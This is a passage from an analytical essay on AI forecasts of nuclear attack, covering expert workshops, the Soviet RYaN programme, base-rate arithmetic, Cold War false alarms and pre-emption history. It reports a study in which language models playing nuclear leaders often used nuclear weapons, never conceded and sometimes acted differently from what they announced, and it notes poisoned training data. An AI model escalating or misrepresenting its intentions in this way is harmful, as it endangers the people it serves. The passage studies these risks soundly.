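- "Alarmists" expected AI to upset the nuclear balance, and some of them would not trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision. Several participants had worked with earlier programs of this kind and been dismayed by how inept they were.
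- "Subversionists" worried most about trickery. An adversary might corrupt the data used to train a model, or move its forces and time its public statements so that the model drew the wrong conclusion.

A sensible leader has another reason to check a forecast, because an enemy could use trickery to exploit a leader who doesn't.

Geist and Lohn's participants agreed that the danger would be greatest just after a new capability arrived, when nobody yet understood its limits, and that it should fall as the system improved. Rautenbach, by contrast, sees danger in a good record, because it leads people to stop checking. Both views could be right if errors become rarer while people become less likely to catch the ones that remain.

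The 2025 workshop, held in Washington on 27 February, had 30 participants from government, universities, think tanks and funders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that presenters were more concerned about AI outputs that were meant to support a rapid decision and that nobody could check than about outputs people could check without time pressure. By that standard, a forecast of an attack some time next month is fairly safe, but a forecast of an attack tonight is close to the worst case. Participants also considered it risky to use AI to predict an adversary's behaviour.

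They also doubted a common argument for AI in nuclear command, that faster analysis gives leaders more time to think. Faster analysis might instead encourage leaders to decide sooner and speed up the whole conflict. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, which funded the workshop, went further in a paper circulated before the meeting. He thought there would probably be no time to verify an AI system's conclusions independently, and that people would be unlikely to contradict a system that reported a launch. In his example, the system reports missiles already in the air. Leaders may have more time before a launch, so his point applies only to forecasts of an attack within hours.

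### Influence without a decision to act

A forecast can bring a launch closer even if no leader decides whether to act on it or wait, which is the decision the SIPRI participants and Rautenbach both imagine. Making warning crews more ready to believe a faint signal is only one of the ways it can do this.

Suppose the model gives an 80 per cent chance of attack and everyone agrees that this does not justify a strike. Planners still update their options for hitting the enemy's launchers. The morning briefing opens with the figure, and advisers who favour patience now have to argue against it. Bombers disperse as a precaution. The adversary sees this and raises its own alert level, which is one of the indicators the model uses, so the next day's figure is 88 per cent. By the time a satellite detects something ambiguous, the president has spent a day preparing for an attack. The president may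 wait for confirmation, as the SIPRI participants expected, but then treat the satellite signal as that confirmation.

How staff present a forecast could matter as much as the figure. In another paper for the Federation of American Scientists workshop, its organiser Jon Wolfsthal compared two displays that could describe the same satellite image, a green box reading "missile fueling identified" and a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected".

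Leaders might not know that AI was involved. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who warned of "false confidence", argues in his article for the Arms Control Association that AI in ordinary intelligence and conventional weapons systems will influence nuclear decisions indirectly. In a crisis, he says, there may be no time to ask how. He concedes that some of these effects may differ little from what happened before AI, and presidents have always depended on what their staff chose to show them. But a president can ask a human analyst how they know something. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, which would at least let a president know to ask about it.

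Existing warning systems already narrow a leader's role. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, quotes the physicist Richard Garwin as writing that they reduce it "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors" that a massive attack is under way. According to the National Security Archive, Garwin himself saw launch under attack in the Carter years as a way to strengthen deterrence. With a forecast, the leader would be endorsing a model's prediction of something that had not happened yet.

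AI could also influence leaders towards restraint. Sankaran proposes an algorithm that would look for evidence that an alert was false and present it to decision makers when they were most afraid. Its designers could train it on real false alarms from the past.

### The points in dispute

The disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. How reliable could a forecast of nuclear attack be? One SIPRI participant doubted that anyone could build a useful system. Rautenbach expects states to deploy flawed ones anyway.
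2. What do people do when they are short of time and afraid? Rautenbach predicts impatience, but the past cases that Rautenbach cites are mostly of people who held back.
3. Would there be any confirmation to wait for, and would it be independent of the forecast? Even a patient leader needs working sensors or a source that the model has not already used.
4. Would trust in machines replace checking? The SIPRI participants assumed that leaders would remain sceptical, and Rautenbach thinks the scepticism may not last.
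5. Does waiting defeat the purpose of the forecast? It does if the purpose is to strike first. If the purpose is to move bombers, question agents or call the other side, a government can use the forecast and still wait.

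## How reliable a forecast of nuclear attack could be

The Soviet Union spent most of the 1980s trying to build a forecasting system like the one the SIPRI participants discussed. The programme was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". No attack was coming, so RYaN can only show how such a system behaves when there is no attack to predict. A modern system would be in that situation almost every day.

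### The Soviet precedent

RYaN combined a computer model with a worldwide watch for signs of attack, and accounts often conflate the two. Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the government partly declassified in 2015. It describes a computer program that the KGB, the Soviet security service, began using in 1979. The program held 40,000 weighted pieces of data, and about 200 employees kept it up to date. Its developers reportedly chose the military, political and economic factors that they thought had decided the Second World War.

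The program fixed American power at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. KGB experts thought a score of 60 would make the country safe from an American first strike and anything below 40 would leave it dangerously inferior. By 1984 the score was 45. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, is said to have received monthly reports based on the program.

As the board describes it, the score measured the balance of power, so it could fall even if no one in Washington was preparing an attack. The forecast of an attack rested on the KGB analysts' assumption that the United States might attack if it ever got far enough ahead. More data could not have corrected that assumption, because the model only measured how far ahead the Americans were. The Russian expert at the SIPRI workshops expected planners' beliefs to get into modern software in much the same way.

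The KGB began watching for signs of attack in 1981. According to speeches published by the National Security Archive (2018), its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told officers that their main objective was not to miss American preparations for a nuclear strike. In February 1983 a cable asked KGB stations abroad to find out where leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. The Archive considers many of these poor indicators, but thinks others, such as activity at missile depots, might have revealed a real attack.

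The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) also mixes military preparations with less specific signs. It lists nuclear weapons leaving storage and submarines hurrying out of port, along with a crowded car park at the White House, officials suddenly leaving dinners and balls, and former presidents arriving in Washington. Several of the signs in Washington would also appear before a state funeral.

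Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, studied the files of the East German security service, the Stasi, which helped to run the watch. By 1986 the Stasi could cover 226 of the 292 indicators, to varying degrees. The two services apparently never ranked or weighted the indicators, and the files do not show how many would have had to appear before anyone declared that an attack was coming. Fischer found only a brief mention of the danger of a false conclusion.

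The reports going into the system were also biased. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. Headquarters was then alarmed by the reports it had asked for and demanded more. A model trained on such reports would partly measure its own side's anxiety. Some of the people in charge saw the problem. In August 1984 a senior KGB officer, Lev Shapkin, told the Stasi that the indicators needed revision and worried about being deceived by them. The last KGB chairman, Vadim Bakatin, later described the programme as little more than regular reports that nobody planned to drop nuclear bombs on the country in the next few days. His description is hard to reconcile with Gordievsky's account, although both could be true of different years.

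### How near war came in 1983

The main dispute about RYaN concerns November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The February cable had warned that a real attack would probably come under cover of manoeuvres. Gordievsky recalled that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its stations urgent telegrams about a nonexistent alert at American bases.

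The Soviet Union put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Viktor Yesin, then serving in the missile forces, later said that his and other nuclear units also went on combat alert. The National Security Archive found no evidence that a launch was imminent, but rejects the view that there was no crisis. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that some Soviet leaders had feared an attack, and that American intelligence had been wrong to dismiss their warnings as propaganda.

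Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, drawing on archives across the former Warsaw Pact. According to these records, RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and its list of indicators was not final until 1986. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the main decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance. Miles found no sign that Soviet leaders considered striking first. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, also thinks the usual story that RYaN played a central part in the crisis is "probably wrong".

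Yesin's statements can support both sides of this argument, since he also told an interviewer that Soviet commanders knew NATO was only holding an exercise. The two statements are compatible, because commanders can raise the alert as a precaution even when they believe they are watching a drill. Miles probably has the better evidence on RYaN's role, although the KGB's own archive is still closed. The board relied partly on Gordievsky and on sources whose identities remain secret, while Miles used documents from the services that were building the system.

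If Miles is right, Soviet leaders in 1983 did not yet have a forecast they trusted, so their restraint that year is weak evidence of how leaders would treat one. If the board is right, the Politburo was receiving scores not far above the danger line and did not attack. A partly blacked-out passage in the board's report mentions a pre-emptive strike within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the board found no military plans tied to the model and could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo.

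### What a warning would be worth

Suppose engineers built a system that avoided all of RYaN's mistakes. It gives a warning on 90 per cent of the days when an attack is coming. Its false alarm rate, the share of days without a coming attack on which it still gives a warning, is only 1 per cent. How likely a warning is to be correct also depends on the base rate, which is how often attacks happen in comparable situations, though most people would take any warning from this system very seriously.

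Over 100,000 days with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack each day, an attack would come on 100 days. The system would flag 90 of those, along with 999 of the 99,900 days without an attack. Of its 1,089 warnings, 90 would be right, so a warning would mean about an 8 per cent chance of attack.

The same sum can be done with odds:

odds after the warning = odds before it × (share of attacks flagged ÷ false alarm rate)

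Here the warning multiplies the odds of attack by 90, but if the odds were very low to begin with, they can still be low afterwards. In a much worse crisis, with a 1 in 100 chance of attack each day, the same warning raises the probability of attack to about 48 per cent. The table gives other cases, all for a system that flags 90 per cent of attacks.

| Chance of attack that day, before the warning | False alarm rate | Chance of attack, given the warning |
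|---|---|---|
| 1 in 135,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.07% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,400 | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 21,000 | 95% |

A daily chance of 1 in 1,000 is already a level for a crisis. If it lasted for a year, the chance of an attack that year would be about 31 per cent. The top row is closer to ordinary tension. It is based on *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2026), which reports an expert forecast of a 1.3 per cent chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030. Spread evenly over the days from March 2026 to the end of 2030, that is roughly 1 in 135,000 a day. At that rate, about one warning in 1,500 would be right.

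The performance in the bottom row is the hardest to achieve, and demonstrating it would be harder still. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false alarm rate is no higher than 1 in 21,000, the operators would have to run the system for about 63,000 attack-free days, or 173 years, without a false alarm. Fewer than 30,000 days have passed since the bombing of Nagasaki. One false alarm would raise the requirement to about 100,000 days.

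Engineers could shorten the wait by monitoring several pairs of states at once or running the system on old intelligence data. The extra days would help less than their number suggests, because most would be calm and easy to classify. The hard part is avoiding false alarms on days that look like the eve of war. Those days come in clusters and resemble one another, so ten days of one crisis are not ten separate tests. Nobody could measure the other figure, the 90 per cent of attacks flagged, without attacks.

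A warning that raises the estimated chance of attack from 0.1 to 8 per cent might still be a good reason to wake the head of government, and confirmation from a truly independent source would multiply the odds again. But a leader who hears that the system catches 90 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on only 1 per cent of days without one could easily take the chance of attack to be above 90 per cent.

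### Where the base rate would come from

Everything in the table depends on the first column, and experts disagree about what belongs there. The best evidence is the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), which reports three one-day workshops held in 2024 on North Korea, Russia and China. Each had twelve to fourteen participants, and 36 people in all completed the exercise. They included nuclear specialists, experts on the countries concerned and forecasters with strong records.

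Each workshop considered four invented crises set in 2029, all of which opened with 25 deaths. Participants had to estimate the chance that a crisis would climb from each of these steps to the next:

1. another 100 deaths
2. a nuclear alert by the adversary
3. the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region
4. American nuclear use
5. a nuclear attack by the adversary on an American state.

They could also give a chance of skipping steps. They discussed how each step might come about but kept their numbers to themselves.

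The answers hardly overlapped. For one of the Chinese crises, estimates of the chance of reaching the last step, all-out nuclear war, differed by twenty orders of magnitude. The Carnegie Endowment illustrates the gap by imagining the crisis repeated once a second. The average wait for all-out nuclear war would be eleven seconds on one participant's figures and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe on another's.

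Part of this spread arises because disagreements about each of the five steps multiply. Someone who gives every step a 10 per cent chance arrives at 1 in 100,000 for the last one, while someone who gives every step 1 per cent arrives at 1 in 10 billion. People who gave the very smallest estimates probably all meant "this won't happen". Participants also disagreed about the route to all-out war. On average, they gave their own favourite route a 70 to 75 per cent chance, but for every crisis they named at least five different favourites. Expertise made no difference to how likely they thought escalation was.

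Workshop participants faced a harder question than an intelligence service would in a real crisis. They had a one-page scenario and no time limit on the forecast, and even a nuclear test counted as use if it took place outside the country's own territory. Analysts with satellite images and intercepted messages would probably agree more closely, but even differences that were small by the workshops' standards would matter a great deal. If one adviser starts from a 1 in 100 chance of attack and another from 1 in 100,000, a warning that raises the first adviser's estimate to 48 per cent would raise the second's to only about 1 in 1,100.

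Governments use numerical forecasts of nuclear attack even when they can't check their accuracy. The Carnegie Endowment cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account of an American intelligence assessment from autumn 2022, which gave a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The assessment apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow of the consequences. The troops withdrew before anyone encircled them, so the outcome doesn't show whether 50 per cent was a good estimate.

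### Training a model without attacks

The only wartime examples a model could learn from are the two attacks of August 1945, and they are poor ones because Japan did not know that the weapons existed and had none of its own. A model could also learn from near misses, but someone would first have to label each one by how dangerous it was. After four decades of research, historians still disagree about whether November 1983 was dangerous or merely tense.

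Simulations can fill some of the gaps. Engineers know roughly how long it takes to fuel a missile or load a bomber, and they can generate the images and radio traffic that would result. They can cut off half the data to see whether the software still works, or have a team try to fool it. Exercises and past alerts provide real recordings of forces preparing for war.

Simulations cannot show how often real crises end in attack, and this can badly distort a model's forecasts. Suppose that designers train a model on simulated crises, half of which end in attack, because it would learn slowly if only one run in 1,000 did. One day the model gives an 80 per cent chance of attack. That is correct for the simulated crises, where the day's evidence raises the odds of attack from even to four to one. In a real crisis where the chance was 1 in 1,000 to begin with, the same evidence raises it to about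 0.4 per cent. The designers could correct for this with a simple calculation, but only if they knew the real base rate.

Besides corrupting the training data, an adversary could craft inputs that a neural network misidentifies with high confidence, as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green warned in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). They considered machine learning too immature at the time for high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control, though the technology has improved greatly since.

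### Simulated leaders

Researchers could get more data by having language models play the leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study, shows how much the results depend on which model plays. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. Twelve games had a deadline written into the story, and the other nine had no deadline but were limited to 40 turns.

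On every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. They chose their actions at the same time. The options were described in words and ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program imitated an accident by replacing a player's move with a more violent one, and it told only that player that the move was not deliberate.

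| Share of each model's games in which it reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The bottom row represents three cases, and only Gemini's was deliberate. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower move, and the accident rule raised it to the top of the scale. The table counts each player separately. Counting the games in which either side used a nuclear weapon would give a higher figure, which may explain the 95 per cent in press reports.

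For anyone hoping to train a forecasting system this way, the variation matters more than the average. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. A warning system trained on these games would learn a base rate that depended on which model played and how the story was worded. It would also learn that leaders never give in, because no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession in any of the 21 games. Yet in 1962 the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis by withdrawing its missiles.

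The sample is small, with each model appearing only 14 times. The deadlines came with particular stories, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the plot. The models also had nothing at stake outside the simulation, and developers have since released stronger models that might play quite differently. The study is therefore poor evidence of how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons. It does provide good evidence that simulated leaders are no substitute for real ones. Payne also cites an earlier experiment on a US–China crisis in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

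### Skill at forecasting ordinary events

Payne's players also forecast their opponents' moves, and did so fairly well in open-ended games. On a scale up to 1,000, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's move by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Some forecasts in the deadline games were disastrously wrong. In one game, GPT-5.2 had been restrained for 18 turns, often doing less than it announced. This pattern had made Gemini's earlier forecasts accurate, and on the last turn Gemini cited it when forecasting an all-out conventional effort. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

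The same problem would affect a much better forecaster. Suppose that an AI system equals the best professionals on forecasting-tournament questions about elections, prices, ceasefires and the like, which is no longer far-fetched. Hundreds of these questions come up, and most have an answer within months. A forecaster can therefore check whether the events it rates at 10 per cent happen about one time in ten, but it cannot check its forecasts of nuclear attack in this way.

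Tournament scores also barely distinguish between very small probabilities. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 1 per cent receives a penalty of 0.0001 points, and a forecast of 0.01 per cent receives almost none. Two forecasters who gave these probabilities would get almost the same score in nearly any tournament, even though their base rates in the warning calculation differ by a factor of 100.

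A good record on other questions is little evidence that a forecaster can estimate the chance of a nuclear attack. In March 2022, eight human forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon within the next month. According to the Carnegie Endowment, their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion, so at least one of them must have been wrong by a factor of thousands.

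Users could still build a useful track record for an AI system by checking its forecasts of the steps that come before an attack, such as alerts and the dispersal of launchers. They would then know how far to trust it on whether an adversary was preparing to attack, but not on whether the adversary would go on to do so.

### An adversary who has not decided

Even perfect knowledge of an adversary's preparations might not reveal whether it intends to attack, because precautions and exercises can look much like preparations for an attack. In 1983 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, publicly complained that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for war.

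The adversary's leader may also be undecided, even after ordering every preparation. In the United States, one person decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and the Carnegie workshops treated this as a separate source of unpredictability.

If a leader has not decided whether to attack, better software can improve a forecast only up to a limit. Suppose leaders who complete every preparation go on to attack one time in three. A system that detects those preparations perfectly, but has no other evidence, will then be right in one out of three of its warnings of attack. To do better, it would need evidence of the decision itself, such as an intercepted order or a report from someone present when the decision was made. Schaefer and colleagues recount that the KGB and the Stasi made such evidence their main objective, but the Stasi admitted in a 1986 report that the agencies had not obtained it.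 They counted the things they could see instead.

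## What people have done under time pressure and fear

No one has yet observed how a head of government responds to an AI forecast that a nuclear attack will come within the day. The closest evidence comes from false alarms in which warning systems reported missiles in flight. In the four best-known cases, people sought confirmation before doing anything irreversible, but in two of them aircrews started engines or took off before anyone had established whether the alarm was real.

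| Alarm | Cause | Time to resolve it | Who judged it false | Forces readied first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | Test data on the live warning display | Under 6 minutes, or 8 in another account | Officers at several command posts | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip | About 3 minutes to the first all-clear, 33 to the end of the alert | Officers at several command posts | Bomber and tanker crews started their engines |
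| Soviet satellites, 26 September 1983 | Probably sunlight reflected off clouds | 23 minutes until the duty officer was sure | Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer | None known |
| Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995 | Radar crews did not know about a research launch | Minutes | Russian warning officers, perhaps with President Yeltsin | Disputed |

### NORAD's test attack, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Technicians had been testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money.

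Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a report attached to a White House memorandum, Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. Their posts also received data directly from the sensors, and the radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. A conference of officers judged the warning false less than six minutes after it began. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says this took eight minutes.

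By then ten fighters and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war were in the air, though the president was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown had better access to the facts, but he was also trying to reassure the president.

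In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates, later defence secretary, retold a story from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, rang in the night to report some 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, but he decided to wait for a second call confirming the launch and the targets. Odom then called back to report 2,200 missiles. By this account, Brzezinski was a minute from ringing Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

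The story is second-hand and may have been embellished. If it is accurate, Brzezinski waited for confirmation, but he had already concluded that the United States must hit back if the attack was real, and had told Odom to make sure the bombers were taking off. A president who had already decided to retaliate would probably need much less evidence to order a strike than one who was still undecided.

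Carter learned of the alarm only afterwards. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained about this in a message quoted in the notes to Odom's *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, which treats the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Officers at NORAD said they did not tell Carter because they had thought almost from the outset that the warning was very probably false.

### NORAD's faulty chip, 1980

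Seven months later the same network failed in a different way. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that its lines were open. The message had the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Hart and Goldwater investigated for the Senate and published their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, in 1980. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, later compared their account with declassified records in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

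At about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. By the senators' account, officers there called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. About two minutes after the first display, the duty controller sent the alert crews to their bombers and tankers and told them to start the engines. The controller was following standing instructions to alert the aircraft on any indication of attack, which put readying the force ahead of checking the warning. After the alarms, Strategic Air Command told controllers that under most conditions they should first compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data.

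NORAD declared everything clear at 2.28, and the crews soon shut down their engines but stayed on board. The missile counts then reappeared, with Strategic Air Command's display showing 2,020 land-based missiles and the Pentagon's showing 200 from submarines. Officers at all the command posts soon decided that the data were false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

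The alert continued even after NORAD assessed the information as false at 2.40. At 2.49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference, the level below the one that includes the president. Hart and Goldwater explain the conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous, and the conference was an odd way to end an alarm because it triggered precautions of its own. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off at 2.51, eleven minutes after NORAD had judged the data false. The president's airborne command post had taxied into position for take-off near Washington, but a senior officer held it there, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon.

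On 6 June there was a second false alarm. NORAD had put its computers back into the configuration of three days earlier to try to reproduce the fault, and Strategic Air Command's screens showed about 2,000 missiles. The bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD formally ruled out an attack within four minutes, but Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the officers' conference had ended. The officers at the Pentagon had learned something from the first alarm and did not call a Threat Assessment Conference, as the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) noted that afternoon. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists one for that day, probably by mistake.

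Officials disagreed about how dangerous this was. Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, and called starting the engines prudent. In 1985 the GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators have the stronger case on nuclear launch, because sending the bombers to attack would have taken many more steps, all under senior civilian and military control. But the GAO's phrase fairly describes bomber crews starting their engines because of an error that engineers were trying to produce.

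Hart and Goldwater also found that from January 1979 to June 1980, the officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four warnings went on to a Threat Assessment Conference, and none reached the final level, which brings in the president. This is good evidence that a practised organisation can reject false detections, but it doesn't show how a president would respond to one.

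### Petrov and the five missiles, 1983

American procedure spread the judgement across four command posts. In the Soviet alarm of September 1983, much of it fell on Stanislav Petrov, whose centre had to validate warnings from satellites that had entered service only that year. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) write in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that Soviet radars could give leaders perhaps 15 minutes' notice of an attack, and the satellites were supposed to double that. They think the false alarm probably happened because the sun, a satellite and an American missile base in Montana lined up, so that high clouds over the base reflected sunlight towards the satellite.

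Petrov described the night in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). The screen reported a launch, with reliability rated "highest", and then four more. The rules told him to rely on the computer. He had three reasons for doubting it, none of them conclusive:

- Other operators told him they had registered no missiles, though they were only a support service.
- The alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he was not sure a real one could do so that cleanly.
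- He believed that the United States would open a war with a massive strike, and nobody starts one with five missiles.

Stanislav Petrov called headquarters and reported a malfunction. He later put the odds that the attack warning was real at 50–50, and he was sure it was false only when 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

His last reason is the hardest to apply to a forecast. Someone who knows what an attack should look like can find a report of five missiles absurd, but a figure of 80 per cent contains no such detail to judge unless the model also shows the evidence behind it.

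Petrov's judgement in 1983 probably prevented a dangerous alert, though perhaps not a war. He could not launch anything, and several levels of command stood between him and the people who could. According to Chatham House, confirming the alarm might have led to a preliminary command, which would have allowed a launch order to pass through the command chain. Podvig has said that the standard Soviet and Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on home territory before firing. The BBC's claim that Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain in the climate of 1983 is therefore doubtful.

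The decision also depended on one person's judgement. Petrov was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he thought a colleague trained to obey orders would have raised the alarm. His superiors later reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

The 1995 alarm is the only one of the four that may have reached a head of state. On 25 January, a Norwegian and American team launched a four-stage research rocket to study the northern lights. The scientists had notified Russia, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. The rocket's path resembled that of an American submarine missile, and Russian officers had considered that one such missile, exploding at high altitude, might blind their radars before a larger attack.

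The next day Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, contacted his generals, and followed the rocket "from beginning to end". If that is true, he waited. Hoffman (1998) reported in *Cold-War Doctrines Refuse to Die* that the alarm had raised the alert level throughout Russia's strategic forces. Some later Western writers made stronger claims, including one who believed that the generals had advised Yeltsin to launch.

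Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) compares these versions with much calmer Russian ones. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the warning went up to the briefcase automatically, that officers resolved it within minutes, and that it reportedly never reached the launch crews. Podvig doubts that it reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the day after. They had motives to do so: the war in Chechnya had embarrassed the army, and the services that ran the warning system were trying to keep another branch from taking it over. In testimony quoted by the Nuclear Museum, former CIA director James Woolsey told Congress that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert".

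Podvig rates the danger at three out of ten. His doubts are persuasive, but they remove the best example of a leader holding back. Without Yeltsin's case, none of the four alarms is known to have reached a head of state before someone resolved it.

### How far the alarms support the case for waiting

This history is somewhat reassuring for the SIPRI participants. Nobody treated a single display as enough to justify firing. In each case, someone compared the alarm within minutes with another source or with what a real attack should look like. The American officers had rehearsed this thousands of times.

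But four cases are very few. If each alarm had carried a 50 per cent chance of ending in a launch, there would still have been about a 6 per cent chance that none of the four would end in one. The cases we can study are also bound to be ones that ended well, because if someone had failed to wait and started a nuclear war, there might be no archive of the decision and few historians to study it. Record-keeping was patchy too. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no count of false messages caused by its own computers and thought there were two or three a year.

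None of the alarms came while the United States and the Soviet Union were fighting each other, although political tensions were high in September 1983. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that American officers in 1979 and 1980 might have been jumpier, and might have launched bombers, if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious tensions with Moscow. A forecast of nuclear attack would be most likely to come during a crisis.

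The larger difficulty is that all four cases involved detections, not forecasts. Radars that show no missiles can contradict a detection, but not a forecast of a later attack. A false detection is also disproved when no missiles arrive. Petrov had to wait only 23 minutes to learn that he was right, whereas a leader may receive a new false forecast every morning.

People took precautions before they judged whether the warning was real, because the precautions seemed less risky than waiting. Leaders with an AI forecast would probably do the same. They would have days for such precautions instead of minutes, and could escalate a long way before anyone asked whether the forecast was right.

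### How often states strike first

History has more examples of leaders who expected a conventional attack. Dan Reiter (1995), in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, looked at the wars between states since 1816 to see how many were pre-emptive. Reiter counted a war as pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker believed that it would itself come under attack in the short term. Only three qualified:

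- the First World War in 1914
- China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950
- Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

Even in these cases, Reiter found other motives besides fear. One political reason they are rare, on this account, is that the side that fires first looks like the aggressor and may lose its allies' support.

In October 1973, a well-placed Egyptian source warned Israel that war would begin that day, and the Israeli chief of staff asked to strike first from the air. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, largely because she expected to need American help and did not want Israel to be blamed for starting the war. She mobilised reserves instead, and Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon. Meir decided against striking first even though she had a human source, which the SIPRI participants thought leaders would look for.

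The count of three is open to challenge because historians still argue about how much fear of an imminent attack drove the decisions of 1914, and whether Israel's leaders in 1967 expected Egypt to attack first. The count also depends on the definition used, since it would rise under a looser one and might fall to zero under a stricter one.

A more serious objection is that Reiter counted wars, but what matters here is how often leaders strike once they believe an attack is imminent. If leaders have held that belief sixty times since 1816, three pre-emptive wars mean that they struck 5 per cent of the time. If they have held it only six times, the figure is 50 per cent. Nobody has a reliable count, because a government that feared an attack, waited and turned out to be wrong may have left little record of its fear.

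Nuclear weapons could raise or lower the figure. Leaders have more reason to preempt a nuclear attack because it may destroy the capital and much of their force, whereas they can usually fight on after a conventional one, as Meir did. But striking first with nuclear weapons invites retaliation on a scale that Israel did not face in 1967. Reiter's work is a good reason to expect most leaders to hold back after a warning, but a weaker reason to expect it of a leader who thinks the country's missiles will be destroyed in their silos by tomorrow.

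### People playing the president

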